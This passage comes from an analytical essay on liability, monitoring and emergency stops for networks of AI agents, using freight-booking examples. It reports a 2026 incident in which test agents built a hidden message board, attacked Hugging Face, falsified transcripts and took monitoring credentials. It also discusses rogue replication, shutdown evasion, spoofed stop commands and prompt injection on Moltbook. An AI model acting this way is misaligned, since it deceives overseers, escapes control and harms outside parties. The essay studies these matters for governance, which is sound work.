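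By List's conditions, the Hamburg booking probably isn't a group agent. Each service has its own task, but nothing represents the booking as a whole, which is why no service detected the mismatch over the batteries. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face comes closer, since its agents shared a message board and some of them coordinated the others. But OpenAI ran all those agents. Group agency seems to fit best when a single firm runs the agents, which is also when it is least needed in law, because there is already a company to hold liable.

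The main objection is that group liability could shield the firms behind the network. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) summarises a paper by Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, who reject legal personality for AI systems and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons. SmarterArticles quotes technology executive Amit Shah as saying that calling agents autonomous decision makers enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". If five freight firms could assign their liability to a network that owned $10,000, the importer would still lose at least $80,000 after winning its case.

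Companies already pose this danger, because limited liability protects shareholders when a company can't pay. Legislators could reduce it by requiring a network to hold enough capital or insurance to cover likely claims, and by keeping its members liable for the rest. But a fund backed by the members would protect importers just as well without treating the network as a legal person.

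## Whether anyone can see and stop the whole network

A court or a compensation fund might repay the importer, but only after customs officers have seized the drills. To prevent the loss, someone has to notice the problem while the agents are still working and have the power to stop them.

### The population-scale monitoring gap

Suppose 200 routing services react to the same price cut, and each sends three containers through Rotterdam on the same day. The port receives 600 containers when it has room for 400, and the congestion delays everyone. No firm could have found this problem in its own records, because each firm's log contains only three ordinary bookings.

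This is the population-scale monitoring gap that Reid and colleagues describe, and better monitoring inside each firm doesn't close it. Attacks can go unnoticed for the same reason. If someone hides malicious instructions in a tool that many firms use, each firm may notice only one odd call to an outside service, which looks too minor to investigate.

Somebody therefore has to combine records from many firms. Who can do this depends on whether the firms have agreed to common rules:

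| Control | Freight exchange with agreed rules | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The exchange can require it | Firms can adopt a standard, but nobody can compel others to |
| Joint logs | Each firm signs its records and the exchange combines them | Only firms that agree to combine their records |
| Incident reports | The exchange can make them compulsory | Firms can volunteer them |
| Monitoring of the whole population | The exchange can run it | Nobody is in a position to run it yet |
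| A pause for everyone | The exchange can order it | Nobody can order it across platforms |

Most of the other controls depend on identity. Whoever monitors the network and sees 200 services heading for Rotterdam needs to know whether they belong to 200 firms or to one. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues them. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no similar body to issue credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by automatically issuing free security certificates. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

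Joint logs let an investigator follow a booking from one firm to the next. Each firm signs the record of what its own agents did, which commits the firm to one account of events.

Incident reports are probably the cheapest control. If one importer finds that a customs service has stopped asking about batteries, it could warn every other customer by reporting the problem. However, Reid and colleagues observe that firms discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them. This isn't surprising, since reporting an incident embarrasses the firm and benefits its rivals. Compulsory reporting would probably work much better, but it still wouldn't reveal the congestion in Rotterdam before it happened, because no firm would have an incident to report.

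A monitor would have to add up the planned arrivals to catch that problem early. An exchange could do this without reading anyone's prices. On the open web, firms could pool their figures voluntarily, but partial figures can be misleading. If only half the routing services took part, the monitor would count 300 containers and might conclude that the port had spare capacity.

### A swarm with a single owner

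The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a network with a single owner can have this gap too. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. Wijk and colleagues found that the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

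OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents using the board but decided the test didn't need to stop. When OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed. Their repairs unintentionally erased it, but the agents had built a new one by July 8.

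Hugging Face, an outside party, disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, credited its own detection of unusual behaviour. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, a day after another internal alert. The monitoring gap was in effect inside one company, where different teams had different pieces of the evidence.

Even complete logs would not have been fully reliable, so an overseer needs records that the agents can't edit. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Axios reported that the agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

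The agents in this incident ran on one company's computers with reduced safeguards, and many of them had the same aim of getting a passing score, so the incident doesn't test a network of independently run services. Agents from separate firms might have had less reason to cooperate and no shared place to leave messages. But OpenAI could start shutting down the test runs once it understood what was happening, and it could give investigators more than 1,000 transcripts. If the agents had belonged to 700 firms, someone would have had to persuade each firm to do the same.

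### Nursing homes and the size of a network

If monitoring becomes less effective as a network grows, an arrangement that works for five freight firms may fail for 500. Tchuente (2025), in *Too Big to Monitor?*, looks for such a limit among American nursing homes. In his theory, a regulator can monitor homes locally, which is cheaper, or centrally, which better accounts for how they affect one another. He argues that central monitoring becomes the better choice above a certain size.

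Tchuente treats the homes in each county, and those in each corporate chain, as a network. He measures severe failure by the number of homes in a federal programme for persistently poor performers. That number starts to rise more steeply at about 34 homes per chain and seven per county, although his county estimate of 2.20 on a logarithmic scale converts to nine homes. In counties above the threshold, the number of rule violations varied more between homes (a variance of 178, compared with 92), and homes deteriorated more between inspections. Homes in large chains, however, were more alike than those in small chains, and there was no clear evidence that they deteriorated faster.

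The break itself may be an artefact, because Tchuente counts failing homes instead of measuring the share that fail. If one home in 100 failed everywhere, doubling a county from two homes to four would add 0.02 failing homes on average, while doubling it from 20 to 40 would add 0.2. A graph of failing homes against the logarithm of county size, which gives each doubling the same width, would therefore get steeper even if monitoring were equally good everywhere. Tchuente's checks on other data don't rule this out, since the other outcomes he tested were shares.

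The theory has a problem too. Tchuente's formula for the net benefit of monitoring n homes is

n/(1 − λ) + n²φ²/(2K(1 − λ)²),

where λ is how strongly the homes affect one another's efforts, φ is how effective monitoring is, and K is its cost. In the main version, λ is zero under local monitoring. His proof assumes that the benefit of local monitoring then grows only in proportion to n, but the formula still contains n². Suppose φ² is 0.1, K is 1 for local monitoring and 2 for central monitoring, and λ is 0.2 under central monitoring. With 10 homes, central monitoring is better, by 16.4 to 15. With 50 homes, local monitoring is better, by 175 to 160. The model can therefore favour local monitoring in the larger network, which is the opposite of what Tchuente concludes.

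The worsening in large counties remains suggestive, but it is a correlation. One federal agency also regulates all the homes, so the data offer no comparison between central and decentralised monitoring. A simpler reason to expect trouble is that the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of firms. Five firms form 10 pairs, while 200 form 19,900. Most pairs will never do business, but a monitor may not know in advance which ones will.

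### Four ways to stop a network

A monitor that finds a problem also needs some way to act on it. Different organisations hold the main means of stopping a network:

| Action | Who can take it | How fast it works | Who else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | At once if services check before every action, otherwise when the credentials expire | Honest services working under the same authority |
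| Freeze payments | Banks, card networks, token issuers, some blockchains | Quickly if a few people can decide, more slowly if members must vote | Firms waiting for money they have earned |
| Delist a service | The registry's operator | At once for new searches, but existing customers can still call the service | Honest customers looking for that service |
| Withdraw hosting or model access | Cloud and AI companies | Quickly once the company decides to act | Everything else the customer runs there |

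#### Revoking credentials

Without a coordinator, a cancellation has to pass down the chain from one service to the next. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a faster method. Revoking one credential would invalidate every credential derived from it, even if the agents didn't cooperate, and contracts would give the revocation legal force. If the importer revoked the authority it gave the quotes service, the routing and payment services would lose the authority they had received through that service.

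This works only if each service checks that its authority is still valid before it acts. Reid and colleagues describe a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The company corrects the limit during negotiations that last several days. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company must then use the marketplace's dispute process. Revocation also can't recover a payment that has already gone through.

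Revoking credentials may leave other access in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from removing its identity, because an agent that has lost only its session may still be registered and trusted elsewhere. But deleting everything could destroy evidence, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, which preserve the records. An importer could suspend a customs agent while someone investigated the missing batteries.

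Agents may also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In a freight network, a rival could use the same trick to cancel bookings. The paper argues that a stop must depend on controls the agent can't alter or get around, and that the law can't create such controls merely by requiring them.

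It can also be hard to replace only the affected credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the company revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The company also advised users to replace their own access tokens, which meant extra work for people who had nothing to do with the attack.

#### Freezing payments

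Blockchains provide the best evidence on emergency freezes, because many of them promised that nobody could interfere. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with fairly minor changes. In 2025, for example, a small group froze $162 million of stolen assets on the Sui network, and holders of 90.9% of the network's stake later voted on how to recover the money.

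Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by how much they stop and who can use them. A freeze might affect one account, one feature, one application, one asset or the whole network. The power to impose it might belong to a few people with cryptographic keys, an appointed council, or all the members through a vote. Among 705 recorded attacks, how long it took to contain the damage varied with who held the power. Freezing a single account or feature contained attacks about as successfully as stopping a whole application or network, and the median time was slightly shorter. However, people may have used narrow freezes mainly on attacks that were easier to contain.

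In freight, a bank could freeze the account of one fraudulent insurer without stopping payments to the others. But a freeze works only on agents that need money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running on OpenAI's computers, so freezing payments probably wouldn't have stopped them.

#### Delisting services and withdrawing hosting

Removing a service from a registry can stop new customers from finding it, but callers who already have its address can keep using it. Removal also requires someone to review the entries. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If agents also fill the registries, there may be no human operator who can remove a tool that secretly collects its users' data.

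Withdrawing hosting is more powerful because it stops the agent itself. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machines, and an AI company can refuse requests to its model. Some hardware can act more narrowly by isolating an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA states that its Sentry design can do this within milliseconds when an agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. But the insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers depends on neither a cloud company nor an AI company, and a firm cut off by one host can move to another.

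An agent might eventually make that move by itself. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. The researchers recommend limits on spending, computing resources and the number of copies. Each firm can limit its own agents this way, but nobody can impose these limits across the open web.

### A stop button as a single point of failure

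A control that can stop every agent can also do so by mistake. Callers who check a list of expelled firms before every booking depend on that list, and agents whose credentials expire quickly depend on the issuer in a similar way. If credentials last an hour, a revoked agent can continue for at most an hour, but an hour-long outage at the issuer stops every agent. If credentials last 24 hours, a revoked agent can continue for up to a day, but an outage as long as the 14.5-hour one at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 would stop only about 60% of agents, assuming renewals are spread evenly through the day.

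Dividing the power to stop the network can reduce this risk. Suppose a freight exchange appoints five people who can order a pause. Each has a 5% chance of losing their key to an attacker during a year, and an 80% chance of responding within ten minutes in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Who must approve a pause | Chance that an attacker could order one within a year | Chance of a real pause within ten minutes |
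|---|---|---|
| One designated person | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of the five | 23% | 99.97% |
| Any three of the five | 0.12% | 94% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 33% |

Requiring any three of the five is safer and faster than relying on one designated person. The advantage would shrink if all five kept their keys in the same software, because one flaw could then expose them all. The rule also doesn't prevent the five from agreeing to misuse the power, for example to shut out a new carrier.

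Emergency powers can also outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. A freight exchange could make every pause end after two hours unless its members voted to extend it. A few people could then close the market quickly but couldn't keep it closed by themselves.

None of this provides a way to stop the open web. Reid and colleagues point out that a halt would have to work across several platforms, whose operators have no forum for acting together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted thousands of honest businesses. If a registry paused 1,000 bookings to stop one fraud, and each delay cost $200, it could face claims for $200,000 even if it had prevented a larger loss, so it would have good reason to wait.

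### Training a model without an off switch

People who want to train AI models without a central company face a similar problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation directs the work across distant data centres, so it can stop the work. In decentralised training, volunteers or businesses contribute computing power without a central coordinator.

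The most decentralised design is a peer-to-peer network, in which the contributors' machines coordinate the training among themselves. If one machine fails, the others reorganise and continue. This makes training more reliable, but it also means an authority can't stop the training by shutting down one machine. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. When they wrote in July 2025, no training system was fully decentralised, although start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on machines on several continents.

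Governments can still intervene through computing power, because running a powerful model at scale usually takes specialised chips in large data centres. A peer-to-peer network might remove that option by spreading the work over many smaller sites, and it could also be hard to detect. During one training run over the internet, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think operators could disguise such patterns further.

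A freight network is in some ways easier to stop than a training run, because the drills have to pass through ports and carriers want payment in money they can spend. Shutting down a training run also doesn't remove copies of the model that people have already saved. But a service network can do harm much sooner, since its agents can act on the world from their first day.

### Open records and many watchers

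Defenders of networks without a coordinator have a good reply to the monitoring gap. In an open network, anyone can look for problems that a single operator might miss or hide. Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its side when OpenAI had not yet connected the evidence on its side. An independent firm also has less reason to keep quiet about problems with another firm's agents than with its own.

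Researchers could study Moltbook, the social network for agents, without an invitation because its posts were public. In 72 hours, they documented 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in those posts, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. Similarly, the researchers who flagged suspicious reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries could trace the accounts because the payments were on public ledgers. Wijk and colleagues could examine the July incident only because OpenAI let them in, and a less cooperative company could have refused. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes anything withheld that was important to their conclusions.

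But a public record may be unreliable. Reid and colleagues report that a flaw in Moltbook let people edit any post without proving who they were, so a harmless post could become malicious after someone had checked it. A ledger with many copies would prevent such changes, but it wouldn't make the messages understandable. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may gradually adopt compressed forms of communication that people can't read. An open record of such messages would help only watchers with tools to translate them.

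Having many watchers also doesn't ensure that any of them will act. The researchers counted the malicious posts on Moltbook, but that didn't remove them. Even at OpenAI, where staff could stop the test, the people who handled the June alert decided not to. In an open network, a watcher would have to persuade the bank, the registry or the hosting company to act, and each might want its own proof first.

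Firms also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A carrier won't want its rivals to read its customers' orders, and publishing every price could make collusion easier. In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents kept prices high even though all they knew about their competitor was its past prices. Some facts are therefore more practical to publish than others. An exchange could publish the number of containers heading for each port every hour and keep individual bookings private. Anyone could then see that 600 containers were heading for a port with room for 400.
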